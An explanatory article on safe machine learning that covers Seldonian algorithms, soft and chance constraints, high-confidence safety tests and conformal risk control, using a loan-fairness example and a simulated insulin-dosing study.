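# Safe machine learning algorithms with fixed definitions of unsafe behaviour, and what those definitions cost in practice

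## Defining unsafe behaviour for a learning algorithm

A machine learning algorithm takes data and returns a model, a rule that makes predictions or decisions about new cases. Banks use such models to screen loan applicants, and hospitals use them to help with diagnosis. A model can be accurate on average and still do harm, for example by refusing women loans far more often than men. Safe machine learning is research that tries to keep such harm within a stated limit, and some of its algorithms come with a proof that the limit will hold with high probability.

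Any such proof needs a definition of unsafe behaviour that a computer can evaluate. Either the designer, who invents the algorithm, or the user, who applies it to a problem, could write that definition. A user such as a bank may know a great deal about lending but little about statistics. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) argued in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* that the user should choose the definition. Giguere (2021), a co-author of that paper, judged in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* that most safe algorithms still made strong assumptions about what the definition would look like. A bank whose idea of harm does not meet those assumptions has to change its definition to fit them or go without the guarantee.

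### A loan classifier

Suppose a bank holds records of past borrowers. Each record contains the borrower's features X (income, length of employment, existing debts), the outcome Y (1 if the borrower repaid, 0 if not) and the borrower's sex S. The records form the training data D. A learning algorithm a turns D into a model a(D), or θ for short, which approves or refuses each new applicant using only X. The algorithm's objective, the quantity it is designed to maximise, is accuracy, here the share of applicants for whom the decision matches whether they would repay.

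Sex is a protected attribute in this example, meaning a characteristic by which a fairness definition compares groups. The bank looks at the selection rate of each group, the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, and decides that the rates for women and men should lie no more than 5 percentage points apart. Its definition of unsafe behaviour is a function g that gives every model a number:

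g(θ) = |selection rate of women − selection rate of men| − τ, with τ = 0.05.

The model counts as unsafe when g(θ) is above zero. If it approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15 and g(θ) is 0.10. If it approves 60% and 57%, g(θ) is −0.02 and the model is safe by this definition.

The tolerance τ is the amount of the harmful outcome that the user accepts, and no statistical method can determine it. Bragg and Habli (2018) say in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that engineers have to define "acceptably safe" before they can argue that a system that learns from rewards and costs meets the standard. A cost mechanism that is too protective loses the benefit of using the system, and one that is too liberal raises the risk. The bank faces the same choice when it sets τ. If τ is zero, it may find no useful model, and if τ is 0.30, the constraint would rarely restrict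 the choice of model.

The failure probability δ concerns the training data, not the applicants. Records reach the bank partly by chance, and an unlucky sample can make an unfair model look fair. δ is the largest chance the user will accept that the algorithm returns an unsafe model for this reason. Imagine that the bank could draw many fresh sets of records and run the algorithm on each. With δ = 0.05, at most about one in twenty of the resulting models would have a gap above 5 points. Any particular model either exceeds the limit or does not, and so the probability describes the algorithm. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

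Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The usual way to achieve this is a check on held-out data before the algorithm releases a model.

### Four things an algorithm can fix

An algorithm's designer can limit the bank's choice through the definition's content, its mathematical form, the knowledge the user must supply, and the population over which g is calculated.

When the designer fixes the definition of unsafe behaviour, the user can guard only against the harm the designer chose. Thomas and colleagues point to earlier methods in reinforcement learning, which trains systems to make a sequence of decisions. These methods guaranteed with high probability that a new decision rule would do no worse than the old one on its main objective, but the user could not rule out any other harm. If the objective is to keep a diabetic patient's blood sugar close to its ideal level on average, the guarantee does not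 cover an increase in dangerously low readings.

Lending shows why a single built-in definition of harm rarely suits everyone. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) describe a system that assessed loans for solar panels in rural India. Applicants want approval whether or not they can repay. The lender wants to approve only those likely to repay, and society wants protected groups to face no discrimination. An ordinary loss function, which penalises wrong predictions, reflects the lender's interests but not those of applicants or society.

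An algorithm may instead fix the form of g without fixing which harm it measures. Giguere explains that many early Seldonian algorithms required g to be a single average minus a tolerance, E[H | C] − τ, where H is a measurable property of each case and C is the condition that selects the cases to count. The share of creditworthy women whom the model refuses fits this form. The bank's gap between two selection rates does not fit directly, and a ratio of rates does not fit at all.

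Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D*, part of the documentation for a toolkit of Seldonian algorithms, uses a ratio of this sort. It takes credit records of 1,000 people from a German data set and compares the shares of men and women whom the model labels a high credit risk. The smaller share must be at least 0.9 times the larger, with δ = 0.05. The tutorial also runs Fairlearn, an open-source fairness library, but uses the nearest equivalent constraint because it found Fairlearn's definitions "rigid". The tutorial promotes a competing tool, and it reports that the results hardly changed when its own constraint was rewritten to match Fairlearn's, so the rigidity made little difference in that instance.

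The choice of which outcome the formula counts can matter more. If a model labels 5% of women and 10% of men as high risk, the ratio of those shares is 0.5, far below the threshold of 0.9. The same model labels 95% of women and 90% of men as low risk, and the ratio of those shares is about 0.95, which passes the same threshold.

The knowledge an algorithm requires is a less visible restriction. In principle a user may be free to define g in any way, but only by supplying a list of safe parameters, a well-chosen weight or a full description of the applicant population. The older methods below show how much knowledge a user may need.

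The value of g(θ) depends on the population it describes, normally the one the training data came from. If the bank moves into a new region, or a recession changes who applies, the true gap changes too. Giguere calls the guarantees of existing Seldonian algorithms extremely brittle because any change in the data distribution voids them. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that the user may be unable to find out which distribution the samples came from, which rules out the standard corrections. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) extends the Seldonian guarantee to language models, but still assumes that the prompts people send after release follow the same distribution as the training prompts.

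The following sections describe which of these restrictions each main family of safe algorithms imposes. Loosening one restriction does not loosen the others. For example, an algorithm can accept almost any formula for g and still assume that the applicants never change.

### Why designers restrict the definition

One practical reason for these limits is that nobody can observe g(θ). It depends on all the applicants the bank might see, and the bank has only a finite sample. Statisticians have standard tools for bounding averages from a sample, but ratios are harder to bound because a small change in the data can move them a lot. If a model approves 1 of 50 women and 2 of 50 men, the ratio of selection rates is 0.5. Approving one more woman would raise the ratio to 1, while the difference between the rates would only fall from 2 percentage points to zero. A designer who allows ratios needs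 a bound that accounts for such swings.

The algorithm also has to search for a good model while respecting g. Most training methods search in small steps that follow the slope of the objective. But each approval decision is either 0 or 1, so a tiny change in the parameters usually alters no decision, and the selection gap has no slope to follow. Designers often substitute a smooth quantity, such as the average predicted probability of repayment. Others accept only convex constraints, for which efficient search methods exist. Thomas and colleagues note that the neighbouring field of data-driven robust optimisation already offered high-probability guarantees, but only for convex constraints and a set of objectives that excluded all the examples in their own paper.

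Finally, the designer wants to prove a guarantee before knowing which definitions banks will ask for. A theorem covers only the definitions that meet its assumptions, and making it more general means the algorithm needs more data. Bounds that hold for every possible distribution tend to be loose, and Thomas and colleagues warn that for some problems an algorithm that relies on them might need an impractical amount of data to return any model. Giguere, who favours flexible definitions, concedes that a purpose-built algorithm with a fixed definition may be better where the user cannot accept "no solution".

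### Hard, soft and chance constraints

Long before Seldonian algorithms, users had three ways to put a limit into an optimisation problem. All three can express the bank's requirement in theory, but each needs information the bank is unlikely to have.

A hard constraint excludes unsafe models by restricting the algorithm's search to a set of parameters that the user specifies. This works well when the user can describe the set, as in linear programming, where the constraints are explicit inequalities, or in control problems where engineers know which physical states are dangerous. The bank would need to describe the set of all θ whose selection gap is at most 5 points. The German credit data in the tutorial have 59 input features after recoding, so even a linear classifier has at least 59 weights. The bank does not know which combinations of weights keep the gap small, because that depends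 on how income, debt and employment vary between men and women in the population.

A hard constraint that sets the weight on the applicant's sex to zero is easy to write, but it does not prevent unequal outcomes for men and women, because other features carry much of the same information. Microsoft's *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* reports on a loan model that did not use sex as an input and still produced adverse outcomes at different rates for men and women. The gap was 8 percentage points until the analysts applied a fairness algorithm, which reduced it to 1.

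A soft constraint leaves every model in the search and subtracts a penalty from the objective. The algorithm maximises

accuracy(θ) − λg(θ),

where the user picks the weight λ ≥ 0. Suppose the search comes down to two models. Model A has accuracy 0.90 and a selection gap of 15 points, so its g is 0.10. Model B has accuracy 0.85 and a gap of 3 points, so its g is −0.02. The scores are 0.90 − 0.10λ for A and 0.85 + 0.02λ for B. They are equal when 0.05 = 0.12λ, which gives λ ≈ 0.42, and for any smaller weight the algorithm returns the unsafe model A. To work out 0.42 the bank would need the accuracy and the true g of both models, and by then it could simply pick B.

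A third candidate, Model C, approves men and women at exactly the same rate, so its g is −0.05. Its accuracy is 0.84.

| Model | Accuracy | Selection gap | g | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 0.4 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.850 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.856 | 0.858 | 0.860 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.865 |

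Model B is the most accurate model that meets the bank's requirement, yet no value of λ selects it. The algorithm returns A when λ is below 0.4 and C when it is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4, A and C tie, and both score higher than B. This happens because B lies just under the straight line from A to C on a plot of accuracy against g, and optimizing a weighted sum never selects a point under such a line.

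Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Position* that the same failure occurs in a continuous problem, minimising cos(x) between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The correct answer is x = arcsin(ε). With any penalty weight, the minimum is instead at 0, where cos(x) is larger than it needs to be, or at π/2, which breaks the limit. In convex problems the right weight exists, but somebody still has to find it. In one of the paper's examples, which required at least half of a neural network's weights to be zero, finding an acceptable penalty weight took seven complete training runs.

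A simulation by Thomas and colleagues shows how far off a guess might be. They invented a hiring problem with two equally large groups of applicants. True aptitude averages 1 in one group and −1 in the other, and each résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise. Ordinary linear regression learns to predict two thirds of the résumé score. On average, it therefore rates the stronger group a third of a point too low and the weaker group a third of a point too high, a difference of 0.67 that more data does not remove. Bringing the difference below 0.1 required a λ of about 4.9. The researchers found that value by averaging over 1,000 training sets simulated from a distribution they had written themselves. A real user has only one training set and does not know the distribution. Even a well-chosen λ does not protect against an unlucky sample, because a model can show no difference in a small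 data set and a large one among new applicants.

The weight also has no natural unit. Raising τ from 5 points to 10 visibly relaxes the bank's standard, but lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.3 looks like routine tuning, even though here it replaces model C with the unsafe model A. Ramirez and colleagues consider this loss of accountability the more fundamental problem, and they recommend methods that take the limit as input and adjust the weight during training. They acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a constraint satisfied on the training data need not hold on new data. With these methods, the bank would not have to search for λ, but it would still not get δ.

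Chance constraints do contain a probability. In a chance-constrained program the user requires

Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where W stands for whatever is uncertain about the world, such as the next applicant. The formula resembles the Seldonian one, but the randomness sits elsewhere. Here θ is a fixed model that meets a random case, while in the Seldonian condition the model itself varies with the data behind it. The standard version also assumes that the user knows the distribution of W. For the bank this means the joint distribution of income, debts, repayment and sex among all future applicants. With that in hand it could calculate every model's selection gap exactly.

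Researchers have relaxed the assumption, so that some variants need only a set of distributions that includes the true one, and scenario methods need only samples from the true distribution. Thomas and colleagues object that such variants usually require convex problems or particular families of distributions, and they knew of none in 2019 that could handle their hiring example. Giguere distinguishes Seldonian algorithms from scenario methods less sharply, and regards the existing algorithms as one instance of the setting that scenario methods address.

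The Seldonian approach lets the bank state g, τ and δ and leave the rest to the designer. A newer paper, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), also replaces the tuning of penalty weights with a risk tolerance that the user states directly. The paper points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate one that a third party has already trained. This limitation matters to any bank that buys its credit scores from a vendor.

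Thomas and colleagues exclude from their framework undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. The solar-panel loans show how a definition can miss such behaviour. In that part of India, a surname strongly indicates religion and caste, and Varshney and Alemzadeh found that using it as a feature raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair. A lender there that defined g by sex alone could meet its limit with a model that sorted applicants by caste.

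## Algorithms that certify a single average before releasing a model

Safe policy improvement is the name for the reinforcement learning methods, mentioned above, that protect the user only against a lower score. A policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions, such as the formula that sets a diabetic patient's insulin dose before each meal. Reinforcement learning scores a policy by its expected return J(θ), the average total reward it earns. The user has a working policy θ₀, and the algorithm searches for a better one using the records that θ₀ produced. The built-in definition of unsafe behaviour is

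g(θ) = J(θ₀) − J(θ).

In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published a method that replaces the old policy only when the data show with high confidence that the new one scores better. In 2019, Laroche and two co-authors proposed baseline bootstrapping, which copies the old policy's choices wherever there are too few records to judge an alternative.

Both methods work well if the score includes everything the user cares about, but a score can leave out a serious risk. Suppose a patient's ideal blood sugar is 100 mg/dL and the reward for a day is minus the distance between the reading and 100. The old policy leaves the patient at 160 every day, so its score is −60. The new policy produces a reading of 110 on nine days out of ten and 50 on the tenth. Its average distance is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14, so its score is −14. A safe policy improvement algorithm would accept the new policy,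 and more data would only strengthen the evidence that it scores higher. But a reading of 50 is dangerously low, and the new policy produces one every ten days, while the old policy produced none.

The user could subtract a penalty for low readings from the reward, but that turns the limit into a soft constraint, and the user has to guess the penalty's weight.

### The safety test

Seldonian algorithms define harm separately from the score they optimize. The early form of this definition is g(θ) = E[H | C] − τ. A bank might set H to 1 when the model refuses an applicant and 0 otherwise, let C be the condition that the applicant is a creditworthy woman, and set τ to 0.10. A model is then unsafe if it refuses more than 10% of the creditworthy women in the population.

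The basic design first splits the data in two. Thomas and colleagues' linear regression algorithm uses 20% of the records for training and 80% for the safety test. It chooses one candidate model for its accuracy on the training data, but it also uses that data to predict whether each model would pass the safety test, and it heavily penalises those predicted to fail. One version doubles the margin of error in this prediction, because a candidate that seems barely safe in training will often fail on new data.

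The algorithm then uses the held-out records to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on g for the candidate model. If the bound is at most zero, it releases the model. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found, which Giguere describes as a safe default.

The algorithm must not use the held-out records to choose the candidate. A single unsafe model has at most a 5% chance of passing a test with δ = 0.05. If the algorithm tested 20 unsafe models on the same records and kept any that passed, the chance of keeping at least one could be as high as 20 × 5%, or 100%. A user weakens the guarantee in the same way by changing a setting after receiving No Solution Found and running the test again on the same records.

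Returning No Solution Found counts as safe by definition. This makes sense when the user has a fallback, such as the bank's current scoring rule. Thomas and colleagues note that an algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would trivially satisfy the guarantee.

The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe model, not the share of released models that are unsafe. If training always produces a candidate that refuses 10.1% of creditworthy women, the test stops at least 95% of these candidates and the guarantee holds, but every model that passes is unsafe. A bank that has received No Solution Found many times on fresh data should therefore be more suspicious of the model that finally passes.

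### How much data the test needs

The simplest upper bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only independent cases and a known range for H. If H lies between 0 and 1 and the held-out data contain m cases that meet condition C, then with probability at least 1 − δ

E[H | C] ≤ observed average + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00, so the margin for 1,000 held-out cases is √(3.00/2,000), or about 0.039. A model can therefore pass at τ = 0.10 only if its observed rate is at most 6.1%. With fewer than 150 cases, the margin exceeds 0.10, so even a model that makes no mistakes cannot pass.

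Only the cases that meet C count towards m. If creditworthy women make up a fifth of 1,000 held-out records, the bank has 200 usable cases and the margin grows to 0.087. The model may then wrongly refuse at most 2 of those 200 women.

The number of held-out cases needed rises steeply for rare harms because Hoeffding's margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. When H is a simple yes or no, the user can replace Hoeffding's inequality with an exact binomial bound. For a run without failures, this bound uses the probability of that result if the true rate were τ, which is (1 − τ)^m. The table shows the fewest held-out cases with which a model can pass at δ = 0.05, assuming the harm occurs in none of them.

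| Tolerance τ | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 299 |
| 0.001 | about 1.5 million | 2,995 |

At a tolerance of one in a thousand, Hoeffding's bound needs 500 times as much data as the binomial bound, because it allows for the widest possible spread of outcomes even when the sample suggests that nearly all are zero. The binomial bound avoids this by restricting harm to yes-or-no outcomes, so it cannot account for how much money a customer loses or how severe a reaction was.

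A difference between two groups can also be written as a single average. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm pairs each held-out member of one group with a member of the other and records the difference between the model's errors for the two. It discards any unpaired members of the larger group. To limit the difference in both directions, the algorithm runs the test twice with half the failure probability each time. The bank could treat its gap in selection rates the same way. Each pair would have a value of −1, 0 or 1, which doubles the range. With τ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound would then need about 2,950 pairs even if the observed gap were zero. Pairing does not work for a ratio of rates, which needs a bound that can combine several averages.

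### The t-test version

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee rests on assumptions that are reasonable but not strictly true. Their main example replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Student's t-test, a standard method for small samples. The upper bound becomes

observed average + t × s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of H in the held-out data and t is a constant from statistical tables, about 1.65 for large samples when δ = 0.05. Because s measures the actual spread, the margin is usually much smaller. With 1,000 yes-or-no cases and τ = 0.10, the t-test passes models with an observed rate of up to 8.5%, compared with 6.1% under Hoeffding.

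The t-test assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve. This is nearly true with 1,000 cases and a failure rate near 10%. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% has about a 6% chance of having 85 or fewer failures in the sample, so the test's real failure probability is slightly above the nominal 5%.

The assumption fails for rare harms. If no failure appears in the held-out data, s is zero and so is the upper bound, however few cases were tested. Suppose τ is 0.001 and the true rate is 0.01, ten times the limit. A test on 100 cases has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of showing no failures, and an algorithm using the t-test would then release the model. With Hoeffding's bound or the binomial bound, it would not.

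The tutorial on Seldonian algorithms from UMass Amherst teaches the quasi-Seldonian version because it is more practical and needs less data. Thomas and colleagues make a similar case, noting that high-risk medical research relies on t-tests. They also concede that users may not know which false assumptions an algorithm makes, and they ask designers to state them.

They tested the t-test version on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. Ordinary linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms, set to keep the two average errors within 0.05 of each other, did not show this pattern. A data set of this size with a common outcome is a favourable case for the t-test.

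### The simulated insulin experiment

Thomas and colleagues also built a reinforcement learning algorithm that lets the user define harm as something other than a lower score. The user supplies a harm score for each recorded history, and g is the average harm under the new policy minus the average under the old one. They classify this algorithm as quasi-Seldonian in their supplement.

They tested it on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, using a detailed simulator of human metabolism in place of a patient. Each policy was a bolus calculator, which works out how much insulin to inject before a meal. Each history covered one day. The harm score measured low blood sugar, with especially large penalties for dangerously low readings. A policy was unsafe if its harm score was higher than the starting policy's.

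The researchers compared it with a similar algorithm that had no safety constraint. This second algorithm used importance sampling, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records of an old one. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose the dose given on a certain day, that day counts double. The second algorithm returned the policy with the highest estimated reward. Its reward already included a penalty for low blood sugar, so the comparison also tested the soft constraint.

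In 200 trials, the standard algorithm often returned policies that increased low blood sugar. Some of these also scored worse than the starting policy on the reward. The Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. If the trials were independent, the true failure rate is unlikely to be above about 1.5%, given no failures in 200 trials.

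That figure applies only inside the simulator, where the researchers could repeat months of treatment 200 times and check the true effect of each policy, which nobody can do with a patient. The guarantee also does not cover real patients falling ill or changing their diet. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle and say neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

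This definition of harm only forbids an increase over the starting policy, so if a doctor's original settings already cause frequent lows, the algorithm may leave them as they are. And because g is a single average, a policy can pass by replacing many mild lows with an occasional severe one, unless the harm score penalizes severe lows heavily enough to prevent it. To set these penalties, the user still has to weigh harms against each other, though no longer against reward.

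### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control also certifies a single average but needs much less data. It starts from a trained model and adjusts one parameter, s, which makes the output more cautious as it increases. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the method on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut. The model gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp, and a larger s lowers the probability threshold for marking a pixel. The loss for an image is the share of polyp pixels that the system misses (the false negative rate).

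The user sets aside n labelled images for calibration and chooses a tolerance τ. If R(s) is the average loss on those images and B is the largest possible loss, the algorithm picks the smallest s for which

(n × R(s) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ τ.

The formula treats the next image as having the worst possible loss, so the expected loss on that image is at most τ. This bound requires the calibration images and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that any of them was equally likely to be the new one.

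With 1,000 images and a tolerance of τ = 0.10, the observed loss may be as high as 9.9%, whereas Hoeffding's test would require 6.1% or less. Nine images are enough in principle to meet this tolerance, while Hoeffding's test would need at least 150. In the polyp experiment, which repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data, the average false negative rate was 9.87% against a target of 10%.

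The method achieves this by restricting the definition of harm so that the loss never rises as s increases. The proof compares the chosen s with the one the algorithm would have picked if it had already known the loss on the new image. The chosen s is always at least as cautious. It is therefore also at least as safe, but only because extra caution can never increase the loss.

The false negative rate satisfies the condition because marking more pixels cannot cause the system to miss more of the polyp. The false discovery rate, the share of marked items that are wrong, does not, because removing items can raise or lower it. Suppose a language model answers a medical question with four claims, which a filter scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for confidence, and only the claim scored 0.8 is false. If the system keeps all four claims, 25% of them are false. Raising the threshold to remove the lowest-scoring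 claim increases the rate to 33%, and removing the next increases it to 50%. The rate falls to zero only when the threshold passes 0.8. The original method can therefore limit missed polyps but not false alarms.

### Losses that rise and fall

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the failure can bring the loss arbitrarily close to its largest possible value. Their counterexample uses a long list of settings that all have the same excessive true loss, followed by one that is perfectly safe. The algorithm checks the settings in order and stops at the first that looks acceptable on the calibration data. With enough unsafe settings in the list, one will probably look acceptable by luck.

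For example, suppose 50 settings each fail independently 20% of the time, and the tolerance is 10%. With 19 calibration cases, a setting passes if it fails at most once, which happens about 8% of the time. The probability that at least one of the 50 passes is almost 99%, so the expected loss is close to 20%, twice the tolerance.

One remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The medical answer with four claims would then have a loss of 50% at every setting that keeps the false claim. This restores the original guarantee, but the system may have to discard many true claims to meet its target.

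Another option is to accept a looser guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) proves that when the user chooses among a fixed number of settings, k, using n calibration cases, and losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds the tolerance τ by at most an amount of order √(log k / n). With 100 settings and 1,000 calibration cases this excess is 0.056, so a user who sets τ = 0.10 is only guaranteed an expected loss of at most 0.156. To guarantee 0.10, the user would have to set τ to about 0.044. With 100,000 cases the excess falls to 0.0056. The proof also assumes that the cases are independent and that the last setting on the list has a true expected loss within the tolerance.

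Aldirawi and colleagues showed that this rate is the best possible for the original selection rule, though another rule might do better. The excess in their result shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as Hoeffding's margin does. Conformal risk control needed less data in large part because it required that the loss never rise.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces that requirement with a condition on the algorithm, called stability. An algorithm is β-stable if, when it picks a setting without seeing one of the cases, its loss on that case is on average at most β higher than the loss of a reference algorithm that saw them all. A user who wants an expected loss of at most τ can then aim for τ − β. When the loss never rises with s, β is zero and the method is the same as the original.

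In the experiments, β was small. One experiment used an image classifier that declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, and limited the error rate among the answers it gave. With 1,000 calibration images and a required accuracy of 90%, the estimated β was 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Another experiment limited the false discovery rate on polyp images. With 500 calibration images, β was about 0.00007 and the correction made almost no difference.

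Angelopoulos estimated these values of β by repeatedly resampling the calibration data, and he leaves a proof that this procedure is reliable to future work. In practice, the user has to estimate a quantity from the data instead of verifying a condition with a short argument.

### Controlling the policy instead of the loss

*Conformal Policy Control*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, contains two methods. One modifies conformal risk control for losses that can both rise and fall as the setting changes. It starts from the most cautious setting and moves towards less cautious ones, stopping before the first that fails the check. This prevents it from choosing a setting that looks safe by luck when more cautious settings look unsafe, which the original rule can do. The guarantee still requires that the loss change smoothly with the setting, and that the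 chosen setting change little when one calibration case is replaced by another.

An experiment applied this method to medical answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI language model. Each answer was split into separate claims, and the method limited the false discovery rate, which is the share of false claims among those kept. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, this rate stayed at or below every target tested. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, including the one that uses the worst loss at any more cautious setting.

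The other method applies where no setting affects the loss itself. For example, no threshold changes whether a proposed protein can be made in the laboratory, but the user can change how often the system proposes proteins that cannot. The method combines a safe policy with an optimised one and caps how much more often the combined policy may choose any action than the safe policy does. If the safe policy proposes a certain protein 1% of the time, the optimised policy proposes it 10% of the time and the cap is 3, the combined policy proposes it 3% of the time before rescaling. The algorithm raises the cap step by step, using importance sampling on past records to estimate the loss at each step, and stops before the estimate exceeds τ.

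The algorithm lets the user choose any bounded loss, even one that does not fall steadily as the system becomes more cautious, but the user must start with a policy whose true expected loss is already at most τ. The algorithm must also know the probability that each policy chooses each action, and the cap it selects must be stable when a single record changes. The exact weights used in the proof take too much computation, so the experiments approximate them and therefore test a slightly different procedure from the one the theorem covers.

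In one experiment, the system chose which records to learn from in three data sets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. The researchers had artificially marked some records as off limits. With τ = 0.2, the method kept the violation rate at the target while prediction errors fell. On some of the data sets, its errors were lower than the unconstrained system's.

In another experiment, the system searched for sequences that score well on an artificial test designed to resemble protein engineering. Without control, more than 80% of the proposed sequences were infeasible. Moderate control, with tolerances above 0.6, gave slightly better final results than no control because the system wasted fewer attempts. A tolerance of 0.6 still allows most proposals to fail, which may be acceptable when a failure wastes one laboratory test, but not when it means a dangerous dose of insulin.

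### Guarantees on average and with high probability

Conformal risk control and Seldonian algorithms give different guarantees for the same τ. Conformal risk control limits the average loss over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. If half of those sets lead to a system with a 5% loss and half to one with a 15% loss, the average is 10%, so the conformal guarantee holds at τ = 0.10. A Seldonian algorithm with the same τ and δ = 0.05 could return the system with the 15% loss at most 5% of the time.

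Across the 1,000 splits in the polyp experiment, the false negative rate had a mean of 9.87% and a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results roughly followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the 10% target. Some of that variation comes from measuring each result on only 781 images, but a method designed to keep the average just below the limit will often exceed it in individual runs.

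A user can convert either guarantee into the other, but only by setting a stricter tolerance or accepting a looser bound. To keep the chance that the system's true loss exceeds 0.10 to at most 5%, a user of conformal risk control would have to limit the expected loss to 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.005, which is twenty times stricter. A Seldonian guarantee that holds with 95% probability does not limit the loss in the remaining 5% of cases. With τ = 0.10 and losses of up to 1, the expected loss could reach 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.145.

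Learn then Test, an earlier method from the conformal literature, gives a high-probability guarantee and doesn't require the loss to be monotonic. Angelopoulos compared it, at δ = 0.1, with the average-based methods and found it more conservative. With Learn then Test, the image classifier abstained more often than the accuracy target required, and the results varied more from one sample to the next.

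The better guarantee depends on how often the user calibrates. For a company that recalibrates hundreds of systems, good and bad draws of calibration data can cancel out, so the average describes its total harm well. A hospital that calibrates one system and uses it for years has only one draw, so a high-probability guarantee is more informative about that system.

Neither guarantee protects each individual. *Conformal Policy Control* acknowledges that its guarantee is better suited to decisions about a whole population than about a particular case, and the same is true of a Seldonian test on E[H | C]. A system that misses 10% of polyp tissue on average may miss 2% in most patients and nearly all of it in a few. The user can narrow C to the patients at greatest risk, but a narrower C leaves fewer held-out cases for the test.

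## Fairness algorithms that accept only certain families of constraint

A fairness definition usually compares two or more groups, so it combines several averages and sometimes divides one by another. Researchers have built algorithms that train a model while keeping such a comparison within a limit, but each accepts only definitions with a certain mathematical form.

### Six definitions for the loan classifier

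Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to the bank, and 500 of the women and 750 of the men would repay. The model approves 400 of the creditworthy women and 600 of the creditworthy men. It also approves 50 women and 50 men who would not repay. Write f = 1 for an approval and Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay. The model meets some common definitions of fairness and breaks others:

- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: Pr(f = 1 | women) = Pr(f = 1 | men). The rates are 45% and 65%.
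- Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among creditworthy applicants: Pr(f = 1 | Y = 1, women) = Pr(f = 1 | Y = 1, men). Both rates are 80%.
- Equalized odds requires equal opportunity and also equal approval rates among applicants who would not repay: Pr(f = 1 | Y = 0, women) = Pr(f = 1 | Y = 0, men). These last two rates are 10% and 20%.
- Predictive parity requires approved women and approved men to be equally likely to repay: Pr(Y = 1 | f = 1, women) = Pr(Y = 1 | f = 1, men). The rates are 89% and 92%.
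- The 80% rule requires min(a/b, b/a) ≥ 0.8, where a and b are the selection rates of women and men. The smaller ratio is 0.69.
- Treatment equality requires the ratio of wrongful refusals to wrongful approvals to be the same for women and men. The ratios are 100/50 = 2 and 150/50 = 3.

Under the bank's tolerance of 5 percentage points, this model satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but not demographic parity or equalized odds.

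Small changes in the wording of treatment equality can change the result. The standard definition uses counts, but Giguere describes the measure as the probability of a false positive divided by the probability of a false negative. If those probabilities are shares of all the applicants in a group, the ratios are 0.5 for women and 0.33 for men. If they are error rates, calculated separately for people who would and would not repay, the ratios are 0.5 for women and 1 for men, so men have the higher ratio.

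Demographic parity requires a bank to approve the same share of men and women. If 50% of women and 75% of men would repay their loans, a model that approved exactly those applicants would violate it. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) mentions this flaw and also notes that a bank could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among men and at random among women. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, has neither problem.

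### Replacing selection rates with average scores

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, wanted to enforce the 80% rule in linear classifiers. These multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results to get a score d, and approve the applicant if d is at least zero. The ratio of selection rates is not a convex function of the weights and, like the selection gap, usually has no slope to follow. The researchers therefore limited the covariance between sex and score instead:

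covariance = (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) dᵢ,

where N is the number of training records, zᵢ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and z̄ is the share of women. The user picks a threshold c, and the algorithm keeps the covariance between −c and c. When the groups are equally large, the covariance is a quarter of the difference between their average scores.

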